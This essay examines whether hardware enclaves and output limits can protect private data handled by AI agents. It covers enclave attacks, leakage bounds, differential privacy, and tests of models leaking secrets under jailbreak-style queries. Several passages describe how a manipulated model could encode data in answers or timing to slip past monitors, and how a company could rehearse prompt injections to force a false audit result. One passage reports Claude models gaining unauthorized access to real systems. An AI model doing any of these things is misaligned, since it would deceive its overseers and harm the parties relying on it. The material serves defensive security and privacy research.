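AMD promises that its enclaves hold against a malicious hypervisor and BIOS. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) defeated that protection in *FABRICKED* without physically tampering with the hardware.

When an AMD server starts up, a small security processor fills in a table that lists the owner of every page of memory and the kinds of access allowed. The entries travel to memory across the chip's internal network, which the BIOS helps to configure, even though the enclave's security is not supposed to depend on trusting the BIOS. Researchers changed the BIOS so that the entries did not reach their destination, and the security processor finished without detecting the problem. Because the table was incomplete, the hypervisor could read and change an enclave's memory and fake its attestations. AMD acknowledged the flaw.

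A different flaw, Mior, became public in November 2026, with much the same results. An attacker uses it to send the entries to a device they control, such as a graphics card. *Mior* describes this as a software-only attack, and a server that runs AI models is likely to have a suitable card already. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers accessed the protected memory in all 1,000 attempts on a current AMD chip. In a separate test, they made a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation of a harmless one.

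Skyfall, published the same week, is a side-channel attack that needs only control of the hypervisor. It reads what the processor leaves behind in its cache, a small store of recently used data. The researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues), another software attack on AMD's enclaves, interferes with how a protected program runs.

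AMD takes responsibility for fixing flaws of this kind. It dated its corrections for Mior and Skyfall August 12, but planned to give server makers the full Skyfall update only in November and the Mior update in December. Customers then have to get the updates from the server makers. An attestation can include a machine's patch level, so the parties can refuse a server that lacks the latest fix, but they can't do this for a flaw they haven't heard of. There will probably be more such flaws. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, which introduces Fabricked and a related attack, explains that the settings of AMD's internal network are spread over dozens of components and that nobody can test every combination.

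All these software attacks are on AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel's enclaves are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also looked at Intel but quickly gave up because its equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published enough documentation and code for them to find its mistakes.

An attacker may also be able to redirect a connection meant for a secure enclave without compromising the enclave itself. SC Media reported in July on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into an attack in which a customer checks a genuine enclave but encrypts data for a compromised machine. The protocol verifies what software is running but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the systems affected.

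### What a GPU enclave protects

A GPU enclave depends on the processor beside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's H100 GPU works with that processor. A virtual machine on the processor checks the GPU's attestation and agrees on secret keys with the GPU. It then encrypts data and sends it to the GPU, which decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall prevents the rest of the server from reading that region. Because the virtual machine holds the data first and sets up the GPU, someone who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection.

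Data inside the H100 is unencrypted, but it is hard to reach because the memory is in the same package as the chip. An attacker can't unplug a memory module or insert a cheap interposer, and would have to open the package and risk destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its guarantees.

Sources disagree about whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as one of Blackwell's improvements. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the memory of both generations as access-controlled but unencrypted, because a GPU reads the model's weights on every pass and encrypting them would slow it down too much. *CloakLM* is more likely to be right, because it is nine months newer and the earlier researchers couldn't test Blackwell, which no cloud provider yet offered with the enclave switched on.

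The clearer improvement is in the connections between GPUs. A large model needs several GPUs, and the fast link between H100s was unprotected. *Confidential LLM Inference* therefore advised encrypting the data and sending it through the host, which is slower. Blackwell encrypts the link. NVIDIA's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection across a whole rack of processors and GPUs, according to StorageReview. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that the system had gone into production and that Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and other cloud providers were adopting NVIDIA's enclaves. Encrypted connections make it practical to run a large agent inside one enclave, but they don't protect data in a GPU's memory.

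Gu and colleagues also found that the host can observe some of the activity between the H100 and the processor. The contents of control commands are encrypted, but much of the information around them is not, so the host can see when commands run and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. For some kinds of transfer, large ones take measurably longer than small ones, so their timing reveals something about their size. In an audit, a host might infer when the agents are busy, but not what they are reading. The length of a model's answer or which records it opens can also leak information.

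The researchers couldn't establish whether the protection works for other parts of the system. They scanned the H100's control registers, which hold its settings, from the host. The firewall hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers do. Much of the software is also closed-source, including the part that ordinary AI programs use to send work to the GPU.

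An attacker may not have to break the GPU. With their stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. Using this against software from Phala, the private AI service mentioned earlier, they ran a chat program without enclave protection while the checks still passed. Each attestation may be valid by itself, so the customer also needs proof that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine.

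### Guards, split secrets and better chips

Guards can prevent someone from attaching an interposer, but only to the machine they are watching. If the auditor accepts any server with a valid Intel signature, an attacker can fake one using a key stolen from a server elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to know which machine signed the attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are introducing checks on a server's location, or lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. An auditor with such a list can reject attestations signed with a key from an unlisted chip. Intel points out that owners can identify their machines by the certificates they hold.

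An attacker could still reach a listed server before the guards do. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer while a server is in transit, and that this takes only one brief period of physical access. Someone would have to inspect the server on arrival and guard it from then on. This means trusting a human again, although the guard never sees the records or has to judge their contents. Guards also don't prevent Fabricked or Mior, which a host can carry out without tampering with the hardware.

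Splitting a secret among enclaves from different makers helps against flaws that affect only one maker. If half of a key is in an Intel enclave and half in an AMD one, a host that uses Mior gets only the AMD half. But DDRop affects both makers, so a host that owns both servers could get both halves with two $159 devices. The enclaves would therefore need different hosts as well as different chips. Even then, the pieces have to be combined before a model can read the secret (see the discussion of selling ideas). That would probably happen on an NVIDIA GPU, since in 2025 NVIDIA's was the only GPU enclave available on a large scale.

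The parties could instead run the audit twice, on machines built by different makers and run by different hosts, and accept the answer only if both agree. This makes a fake "no" harder to produce, but the company's records could then leak from either machine. It works better for an audit where the main worry is a forged answer than for the sale of an idea, where the main worry is theft.

Wiping the memory limits how long a secret is exposed. As an alternative to cutting the power between runs, the H100 can delete its keys and erase its protected memory before anyone else can use it. Gu and colleagues found that some of the signals that coordinate the wiping travel unprotected, so a host might be able to interfere with them. Even a perfect wipe comes too late to stop DDRop, which can read the memory while the agents are still working.

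A chip's maker can revoke a stolen key. NVIDIA runs an online service for this, and the program that checks a GPU's attestation uses it to check whether each certificate is still valid. But revocation depends on someone noticing the theft, and the Intel machine whose key was stolen in TEE.fail still counted as up to date. Intel could hardly revoke every key that an attacker might steal this way, because that would disable most of its current server enclaves.

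Chips with better memory encryption would remove the cause of the physical attacks. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the existing encryption with an update, so customers would have to wait for new hardware. Chuang's team thinks that protecting a terabyte of memory without the present weaknesses needs more research. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers also suggested faster memory connections, because their equipment had to slow the memory down. Faster connections are unlikely to be enough by themselves, since DDRop already runs at the full speed of DDR5.

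Open designs would help less directly. AMD is gradually replacing some of its closed start-up code with an open version called openSIL, which Schlüter and colleagues used to work out how the internal network is configured. Publication made the flaw easier to find, for attackers as well as researchers. Over several years, openness should still produce sounder chips than secrecy does, because an enclave's host has physical access to the machine and can study it whether or not the design is public. In the meantime, a maker that publishes more may look less secure than one that publishes little.

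### Who can accept the remaining risk

Two companies that compare their accounts in a commercial cloud are in the best position. Neither controls the server, so to cheat, either would have to break into the cloud provider or bribe someone who works there. The provider has little interest in their accounts and a large business to lose. If the companies insist on the latest patches and on a server known to be in the provider's own building, an enclave seems a reasonable replacement for an accountant's promise of secrecy. It is less reasonable for a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because a dishonest technician with an interposer has much less to lose than the provider.

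In the weekly audit, the enclave's security depends largely on where the server is. If the server is on the AI company's premises, an attestation alone should not convince the auditor, since the company has the access, skill and motive to fake it. If it is on the auditor's premises, the auditor could read the company's trade secrets without leaving a trace. A cloud provider independent of both would be better, though an AI company that runs a large cloud business itself, such as Google, would have to use a competitor's. If the records can't leave the company's building, the auditor would need a locked room there and its own guard.

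Networks that let anyone contribute a server are much more exposed. Secret, a blockchain system for private contracts, gives all its participating enclaves the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A $1,000 attack is a serious risk when one dishonest participant can do that much damage.

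The risk is too high for two rival states unless they add other checks. A state could attack the chips in its own data centers for as long as it liked, and it could order its own citizens to help. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or a government as one way an attacker could get an interposer into a data center. A cloud provider can refuse a bribe more easily than an order from the state where its servers are.

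## How much private data a released result gives away

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and a useful result depends on the private data. The weekly audit releases one word, a negotiation releases a price, and other arrangements release a short report. Before the first run, the parties can work out the most that each result could give away, even if the agents inside try to leak data.

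### Counting what a result can carry

Information theory measures how much a result gives away in bits. A result with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a year of weekly yes-or-no answers carries at most 52.

A one-bit answer can at most double a rival's chance of guessing a secret. A rival who hasn't seen the answer could toss a coin to guess the answer, then use it to guess the secret, and would be right at least half as often as a rival who had seen it. By the same reasoning, k bits can multiply the chance by at most 2^k.

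Whether 52 bits is a lot depends on the secret. A four-digit code could leak in 14 weeks. A 128-bit encryption key would still have 76 unknown bits after a year, but could leak completely in two and a half years. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person among everyone alive. EFF reported that the text a web browser sends to describe itself carries about 10.5 bits on average, so about one in 1,500 other users shares it.

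A 3,000-character report, at 8 bits a character, can carry up to 24,000 bits. The weekly audit would take about 460 years to release that much. An ordinary report carries far less information, because most letters in prose are predictable. But a manipulated model could choose characters that encode other data, and 24,000 bits is enough for about 800 nine-digit account numbers.

The parties can often lower the maximum by choosing a more restrictive format. A price of up to $10 million, stated to the nearest dollar, can carry about 23 bits. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, it carries less than 7 bits. In the example of the two companies that compare customer age groups, Shumailov and colleagues suggest letting the model output any floating-point number. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can carry up to 32 bits. With five age groups, though, the only possible counts are 0 to 5, which need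 less than 3 bits, so the model could use the other 29 or so to send something else.

Ordinary code has to enforce the format of released results, because a model that might leak data can't be trusted to check its own output. Shumailov and colleagues propose defining the permitted outputs as a formal pattern that a program can check exactly, and running that check in a separate enclave from the model.

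### How chosen questions add up

A limit on each answer does little to protect the data if one party can keep choosing new questions. Someone looking for one item in a list of about a million can ask whether it is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Finding one of the audit's 10,000 records takes 14 answers, so an auditor who could choose a new question every week would find it in 14 weeks.

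Counts can give away a record even faster. If the auditor asks how many records contain customer conversations, and then how many do when record 4,817 is left out, the difference between the answers shows whether that record contains one, even though each question looks harmless by itself.

A party can also ask a new question without changing the prompt, by changing the data it submits. When the research groups check whether they are working on the same idea, a dishonest group could submit a list containing only one invented project. A "yes" would tell it that a rival is working on that project, and it could submit a different one the next week.

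The usual remedy is a query budget, which caps the number of answers that may be released from any one set of data. In the weekly audit, both sides sign the question, and repeating it each week reveals little after the first answer because the records are mostly unchanged. Requests to change the question are a greater risk to the company, so the budget should limit those most tightly.

A model that retains nothing between runs can't keep count, so something else has to. An operator might also reset the counter by restarting the program. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google prevents this in a system that studies how people use its apps. The enclaves keep the counter and the data's decryption keys in the same in-memory database, so restarting them to clear the counter would also destroy the keys.

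Making each answer less precise is a poor substitute for limiting how much is released in total. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim studied a database of n records, each a 0 or a 1, that answers questions like "how many records in this group are 1?" with a limited error. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) explains that they proved about n log² n random questions are enough to recover the database with high accuracy if the errors stay below the order of √n. For 10,000 records, √n is 100 and the number of questions is about 1.8 million. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that this doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed.

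Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, reported that a version of this attack worked on real data in Diffix, a commercial query system that answered unlimited questions with high accuracy. An audit that answers 52 questions a year is far from that danger, but a service that lets agents query a database all day could quickly reach 1.8 million questions.

### Adding noise to counts

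Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever else they already know. It works by adding random noise to the answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in one record. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, adding or removing one record makes any output at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 1.1 times.

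Counts suit this method because one record changes a count by at most 1. The standard approach draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 from zero. Changing the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any released figure by at most that factor. With ε = 1, the released count is off by 1 on average, and by more than 10 about once in 22,000 runs.

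If 2,000 of the company's 10,000 records contain customer conversations, an error of 1 or even 10 makes no difference. The enclave could also reliably answer whether there are more than 500, unless the true number is very close to 500. But it can't reliably tell the auditor whether there is even one, because the noise has to hide the presence of any single record. If the answer must be equally reliable whether there is one such record or none, ε = 1 allows it to be right at most 73% of the time, so an auditor looking for a single forbidden record would get the wrong answer in more than a quarter of the weeks.

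Each additional answer weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 52 weekly counts at ε = 1 total 52, which guarantees practically nothing. To keep the year's total at 1, each count would need an ε of 1/52 and would be off by 52 on average, which is still accurate enough for a count of 2,000.

Differential privacy's guarantee also covers only one record at a time. A trade secret that shows up in a thousand records gets almost no protection, because removing all of them could change the answer a lot. In the audit, differential privacy would therefore protect the customers better than it protects the company. Buyers need to ask what a vendor's guarantee covers, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating such claims.

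Google's system combines this kind of noise with a language model. It runs on transcripts from Recorder, an app for Pixel phones, if the user has agreed to share data. The phone encrypts each transcript and uploads it. Inside an enclave, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters reads the transcript and assigns it a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Ordinary code then counts the topics and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy totals. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives an example with ε = 1.

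This design's privacy doesn't depend on the model. Developers can change the prompt as often as they like, and even a question aimed at one user would not expose that user, because the code limits how much one transcript can change the totals. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering a user, but according to Cheu and colleagues it covers one upload, so a person whose phone uploads several times gets weaker protection unless the developers schedule the uploads carefully.

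The amount of noise added to a result can itself reveal private data. To set that amount, the system estimates how many groups a typical person contributes to. Cheu and colleagues describe an attack that would work if the system made this estimate without noise. The attacker mixes Alice's encrypted upload with 99 fake ones, 82 of which contribute to one group and 17 to two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of groups, the 83rd value always equals Alice's. If the system sets its noise by that value, the amount of noise reveals whether Alice contributed to the second group, which might be an embarrassing one. Google therefore adds noise to the estimate too.

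Fake uploads also defeat a simpler rule, releasing a figure only if it describes enough people, because an attacker can add invented people until the group is large enough. Rinberg's design for searching encrypted conversations uses this kind of rule in its last filter, so it would need a way to keep out fake customers.

### Why prose is harder

A written report is a sequence of hundreds of word choices, each of which may depend on the private text, so there is no total to which code can add noise. Many systems instead tell the model to leave out personal details. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* gives Clio, a system for summarizing chatbot conversations, as an example. According to the post, such protection is hard to state formally and may not hold up as models change.

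Generated prose can carry a formal privacy guarantee. A language model scores every possible next token and picks at random among those that score well. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) uses that randomness as the noise the guarantee requires. It runs the model once for each of B private documents, caps each document's effect on any score at C, and averages the results. One document can then move the average by about C/B, and the privacy loss from each token is proportional to (C/B)².

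An earlier method needed a large C because it limited the whole score. It had to average over at least 50 to 100 documents to produce coherent text, which took at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary writing. Vinod and colleagues noticed that most of a score reflects general knowledge of language that the model has without seeing the document. They limit only the difference the document makes, which varies about a tenth as much. This cuts the computation to less than 4 to 8 times that of ordinary writing.

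The method still needs many similar documents. By the formula above, the privacy loss from a report based on one document is 10,000 times that from a report based on a hundred. The method could describe a typical patient note, but it can't describe one inventor's idea or one company's accounts, which is what the parties usually want.

*Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods that rewrite a single text have needed a higher ε, and so a weaker privacy guarantee, to produce useful text. It reports better results from splitting a document into short factual statements, privatizing them, and having a language model write a new document from the privatized statements.

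Another option is to protect only certain words. In *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), the owner of a document marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. For each new token, the model runs once without any of the sensitive words and once more for each group, with that group included. The program then blends the predictions so that the result stays within a fixed distance of the prediction made without the sensitive words. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the owner didn't mark.

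Thareja and colleagues also tested ordinary paraphrasing, in which a model is told to rewrite the document without the sensitive details. An attacker who knew which model did the rewriting and had a short list of candidates for each missing detail could still reliably pick the right one.

### Training a model to withhold secrets

Duddu and He built the most complete attempt so far to let a sealed model answer in free text. They call it a Trusted Model Environment (TME), and it adds defenses against leaks through the answers to the enclave and its attestation. They tested it on three tasks:

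- **Private documents.** One party holds a document and others ask questions about it. In one example, the document describes Old English dialects and the owner wants to hide the words "Tyne", "Mercia" and "Early West Saxon". A question about which language people translated from should still get the answer "Latin".
- **Private sets.** Several parties each hold a set of records and learn only which categories all the sets share, as in the case of the two banks.
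- **Private retrieval.** One party holds a database and others ask questions whose answers are somewhere in it.

The study used three open models, Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. The first defense is extra training, during which a program shifts the model's internal activations in the direction most likely to make it reveal a protected item, and the model learns to withhold the item anyway. The training also penalizes changes to the model's other behavior.

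The second defense uses another model, Qwen3-8B, to check each answer for protected items, including indirect descriptions of them. If Qwen3-8B finds none, the system releases the answer unchanged. Otherwise, Qwen3-8B rewrites the answer without them. If its verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak.

Duddu and He then attacked the system with two kinds of query. Adversarial queries use known tricks to get around a model's training, such as pretending to debug it or showing it two dozen examples of a model complying. Indirect queries ask the model to describe or spell out a protected item. The table gives the share of outputs that contained a protected item word for word, from the best to the worst of the three models.

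| Task and query | No defense | After training | After training, monitoring and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, adversarial | 57–100% | 11–18% | 1% |
| Documents, indirect | 22–63% | 14–33% | 1–5% |
| Sets, adversarial | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Sets, indirect | 15–64% | 10–14% | 3–4% |
| Retrieval, adversarial | 79–100% | 3–23% | 0–3% |
| Retrieval, indirect | 61–100% | 11–89% | 1–5% |

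The first column shows that an enclave alone is not enough to protect the secrets. Even in perfect isolation, all these models would still reveal them to a party who asks in the right way.

Training alone sometimes increased leakage. On retrieval, it raised Gemma's leakage from 61% to 89% under indirect queries and from 0% to 14% under ordinary questions, with no attack. Duddu and He describe the rise under indirect queries as an unintended effect of making a model robust to adversarial ones. The monitor and rewriter reduced leakage to 5% under indirect queries and 0% under ordinary questions, so much of the protection comes from this second defense.

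The defenses reduce accuracy only slightly in most cases. Duddu and He score answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of an answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the score fell by no more than about 0.03. The exception was Gemma on sets, where it fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On general-knowledge and common-sense tests, the models' scores fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

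A model alone answers a question about a document in 2 to 3 seconds. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds to every answer, and the rewriter adds another 29.4 seconds when it is needed, for a total of about 40 seconds. Processing several parties' answers together reduces the time per answer.

### What the timing and the reading reveal

The host of an enclave can't read the answer, but it can see how long the model takes to write it, and longer answers take more time. With the two banks, the host could use that time to estimate how many categories their lists share.

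TME makes the model write exactly 32 + 16k tokens for a batch of k questions, so a single question always gets 48 tokens. The model writes its answer and fills the rest with padding. A one-word answer therefore takes as long as one that fills all 48 tokens, and a longer answer doesn't fit.

The padding covers only the main model. The rewriter runs only when the monitor flags an answer, so a clean answer takes about 11 seconds and a rewritten one about 40. A host that times the answers could therefore tell when a first draft contained a secret. The parties could prevent this by running the rewriter every time and discarding its output when the answer wasn't flagged, but every answer would then take about 40 seconds.

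The time of release can also carry information. If a program may publish a yes-or-no answer at any second within an hour, a compromised model that controls the delay can send 11.8 bits in addition to the answer, which carries at most one bit. An output limit should therefore fix the time of release as well as the permitted words.

Which records a program reads can also reveal private information. When a model answers a question from a large database, the program usually searches for the few records most similar to the question and gives the model only those. The host can't see what the records contain, but it may see which ones the program opened. In TME's tests, an observer who saw only this could pick out the relevant record with a success rate of 0.63.

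TME instead reads every record in a fixed order, whatever the question. The model notes only what is relevant to the question in each record, then writes its answer from the notes. The observer's success rate fell to 0.05, which Duddu and He equate with random guessing.

Processing time grows with the database, at 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record, so the audit's 10,000 records would take between five and nine hours. That is acceptable for a weekly audit, which has to read every record anyway. Duddu and He consider the method impractical above 100,000 records. Several parties can share one pass, and with five of them, each party's overhead fell to about 42% of the overhead for a single party.

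It is harder to hide which records an agent reads when it decides what to look up as it goes. In the audit, it might find an unfamiliar dataset in one record and search the training logs for the dataset's name. If each search has to read all 10,000 records, twenty searches in a row would take four to seven and a half days. The parties would have to restrict how freely the agent can search, or accept that the host learns which records it singled out.

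Even a full scan may leak a little, because a relevant record probably gets a longer note, which takes more time to write. Duddu and He leave padding the notes to future work. Cheu and colleagues write that Google's system could also leak information through the length of encrypted data, timing and memory access.

### How far to trust the low leakage rates

The leakage rates for TME count only leaks of items that a program called Presidio found. Duddu and He used it to find names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, and treated those as the secrets. If Presidio missed an item, the model wasn't trained to withhold it, the monitor didn't check for it, and the results didn't count any leak of it. Duddu and He therefore call their rates a lower bound. In a company's training records, the most valuable secret might be a recipe for mixing datasets, which contains no name or phone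 number for Presidio to find.

They also dropped questions whose correct answer overlapped with a protected item. This makes sense for a test, since no answer to such a question could be both right and safe. But real parties will ask such questions, and someone has to decide in advance whether answering them or protecting the secret takes priority.

Another weakness is that Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor, the rewriter and the judge that counted paraphrased leaks. The judge is therefore likely to miss paraphrases that the monitor missed. The figures in the table come from exact string matching instead. On documents, the judge's rates after all the defenses were between 0% and 5%. On sets, they were identical to the word-for-word rates in every case. That would mean the judge found no purely paraphrased leaks, even under queries designed to produce them, so the result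 needs to be checked by people.

In a test with 200 records, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of the leaks, depending on the task and model. Its catch rate was lowest for OLMo on the sets task, where it missed 13 of about 52 leaks.

All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the model and its checker would fit on one GPU. Larger models might follow their training more reliably, but they might also hide secrets better in harmless-looking text. The tests don't show which effect is stronger.

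A 1% success rate also matters more when an adversary can send many queries. If each adversarial query has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 queries have a 63% chance of extracting at least one protected item. At 5%, 20 queries give about the same chance. TME therefore needs a query budget as much as a plain count does. A signed plan would help more, because it prevents either party from writing a new query after the data has entered the enclave.

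A filter lowers the usual leakage but doesn't limit the worst case, which is the larger problem. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token can carry nearly 17 bits, so even a 48-token answer can carry about 800 bits. For many questions, the parties don't need that much. In the test with private sets, the records fell into 14 categories, and Duddu and He scored each answer by matching it to the nearest category names. An enclave could release those names instead of the model's own words. The answer would then carry at most 14 bits, even if the training and the monitor both failed.

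## Whether the agents inside behave as both sides assume

An output limit caps how much an agent can reveal, but even a one-word answer can be wrong. Attestation identifies the model, but it can't show whether the model recognizes a customer conversation, treats both sides alike or ignores text planted by either side. The parties have to test the model to find that out.

### Whether agents use the protection

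Selling an idea works best if the seller's agent shows the buyer's agent the whole idea. The enclave should make this safe, because it deletes everything if there is no deal. Bottazzi and Park wanted to know whether language models would rely on this protection and disclose the whole idea.

Bottazzi and Park first built a prototype of an app that compared two users' private profiles and revealed them only if the two were a good match, but the profiles varied too much to score reliably. They then used Diplomacy, a board game without dice in which players negotiate alliances. The players' planned moves were the secrets to protect. The researchers compared ordinary games with games in which anything the players disclosed stayed secret unless they reached a formal pact. They expected more alliances under this rule, but the language models formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages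 and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models hadn't recognized that they were protected. The rule itself may also have hindered alliances, since informal talk can build trust even when it doesn't lead to a pact. The paper gives no figures for this trial, so the result is weak evidence at most.

For the main experiment, a buyer's agent asked for an invention's full technical details, and a language model replied as the seller's agent. The model's instructions explained Arrow's paradox and how an enclave gets around it, and told the model to balance progress toward a deal against the risk of a leak. They also gave one of four descriptions of the model's surroundings:

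1. There is no enclave, and messages may leak.
2. There is an enclave, but the model has no way to check this.
3. There is an enclave, and the model has to run an attestation check, which passes.
4. There is an enclave, and the model has to run an attestation check, which fails.

Ten models each tried to sell ten inventions under all four descriptions, with five runs per combination, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the sellers, compared each reply with a list of the invention's details and scored how much the seller had disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table gives the average scores.

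| Seller's model | No enclave | Claim only | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
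| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

On average, an unsupported claim of an enclave raised disclosure by almost half. A passing check raised it only slightly more, and a failing check cut it to well below the level with no enclave.

The average effect of a passing check was small, but it varied widely between models. Seven models disclosed more after it and three disclosed less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash account for most of the decline, and without them the average score would have risen from 0.39 to 0.54. At least half of these two models' replies after a passing check disclosed nothing. But the score covers only the first reply, so an agent that wanted to discuss terms before showing anything would also have scored zero.

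To separate the effect of the check from that of the claim, Bottazzi and Park calculated an index for each model. If C is the change in disclosure when the claim of an enclave replaces the warning, and A is the further change when the check passes, the index is

A / (|C| + |A|).

The index is close to 1 for a model that responds only to the check, close to 0 for one that responds only to the claim, and negative for one that discloses less because of the check. Grok 3 scored 0.97, GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 and GPT-4o scored −0.81. Grok 3 still withheld most of each invention, so a high index doesn't mean that an agent makes full use of the enclave.

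Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The first claim overstates GPT-5.2's reliability, since it disclosed 44% of the details after a failed check. For an inventor, that is worse than GPT-4o's silence because disclosing too much may lose them the invention rather than just a sale.

None of the models ran in a real enclave, and the "check" was a tool that returned a prepared answer. This was partly to save money, but Bottazzi and Park also point out that nobody outside a real enclave could have read the replies to score them. A test enclave could solve that problem by running a program that releases the transcripts, since the test inventions are not secret. Newer models have replaced all ten, and the two that reacted worst to a passing check were among the older ones, so current agents may behave differently. The instructions also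 gave the models a reason to hold back. In the economic model behind the experiment, an inventor would tell the agent to disclose everything, and a current agent might well obey.

An agent can't tell from the inside whether it is running in an enclave, because the computation is the same as on an ordinary server. It has only the text it receives, and a dishonest host can supply text falsely reporting that the enclave passed a check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the instructions for a security test wrongly stated that a Claude model was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

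The parties should therefore have the attestation checked outside the agent. The seller's own software can do this and send the idea only if the check passes, as the company does with its records in the weekly audit. An agent in a fake enclave then never receives the idea, even if it is fooled into treating the enclave as real.

### An open model or a closed one

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so each side can test it on its own machines with as many invented records as it likes. In practice, examining a model mostly means running such tests, because nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads code.

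A dishonest company can use the same freedom to rehearse a prompt injection. Suppose it wants a false "no", and each version of its planted text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Trying one version a week in real audits would take about 19 years on average, and the auditor might notice. On a private copy of the model, the company could try 3,000 versions, which would give it a 95% chance of finding one that works, and then submit only that one. Language models normally choose their words partly at random. If the plan fixes those random choices in advance, a version that worked in rehearsal will also work in the enclave.

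The enclave should therefore make its random choices only after the company has published its commitment to the records. If a planted text has an independent 80% chance of working each week, it has only an 11% chance of working ten weeks in a row. The enclave could also pick the model at random from a short list at that point, so that the company has to prepare for every model on it. The list helps less if the same text misleads all of them.

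The company has no copy of a closed model, because the maker keeps the weights private. But if the maker sells access to the model, the company can still practice manipulating it over the internet, although the maker may notice. The parties also have to trust the maker. Suppose a rival AI company built the model and can find out the audit's weekly answers. It could have trained the model to answer "yes" whenever the records show that the audited company uses a certain training technique. The audited company would protest that it had used no customer conversations and might clear its name, but the rival would already have learned about the technique. The output limit keeps this leak to one bit a week, which some parties might accept in exchange for a model that is harder to manipulate.

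In an audit of an AI company, the maker of almost any closed model has a conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the leading models in the index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis described in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Auditors would also want to inspect these companies, so the most capable closed model would come from the audited company or one of its competitors. An open model therefore seems the better choice, unless the parties can agree on an independent maker or on several makers whose models must produce the same result.

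### How often planted text succeeds

Some developers now report that no prompt injections succeed in their tests. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites Google's figure of a 0% success rate for injections against its Gemini 4 Carbon model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test the company published.

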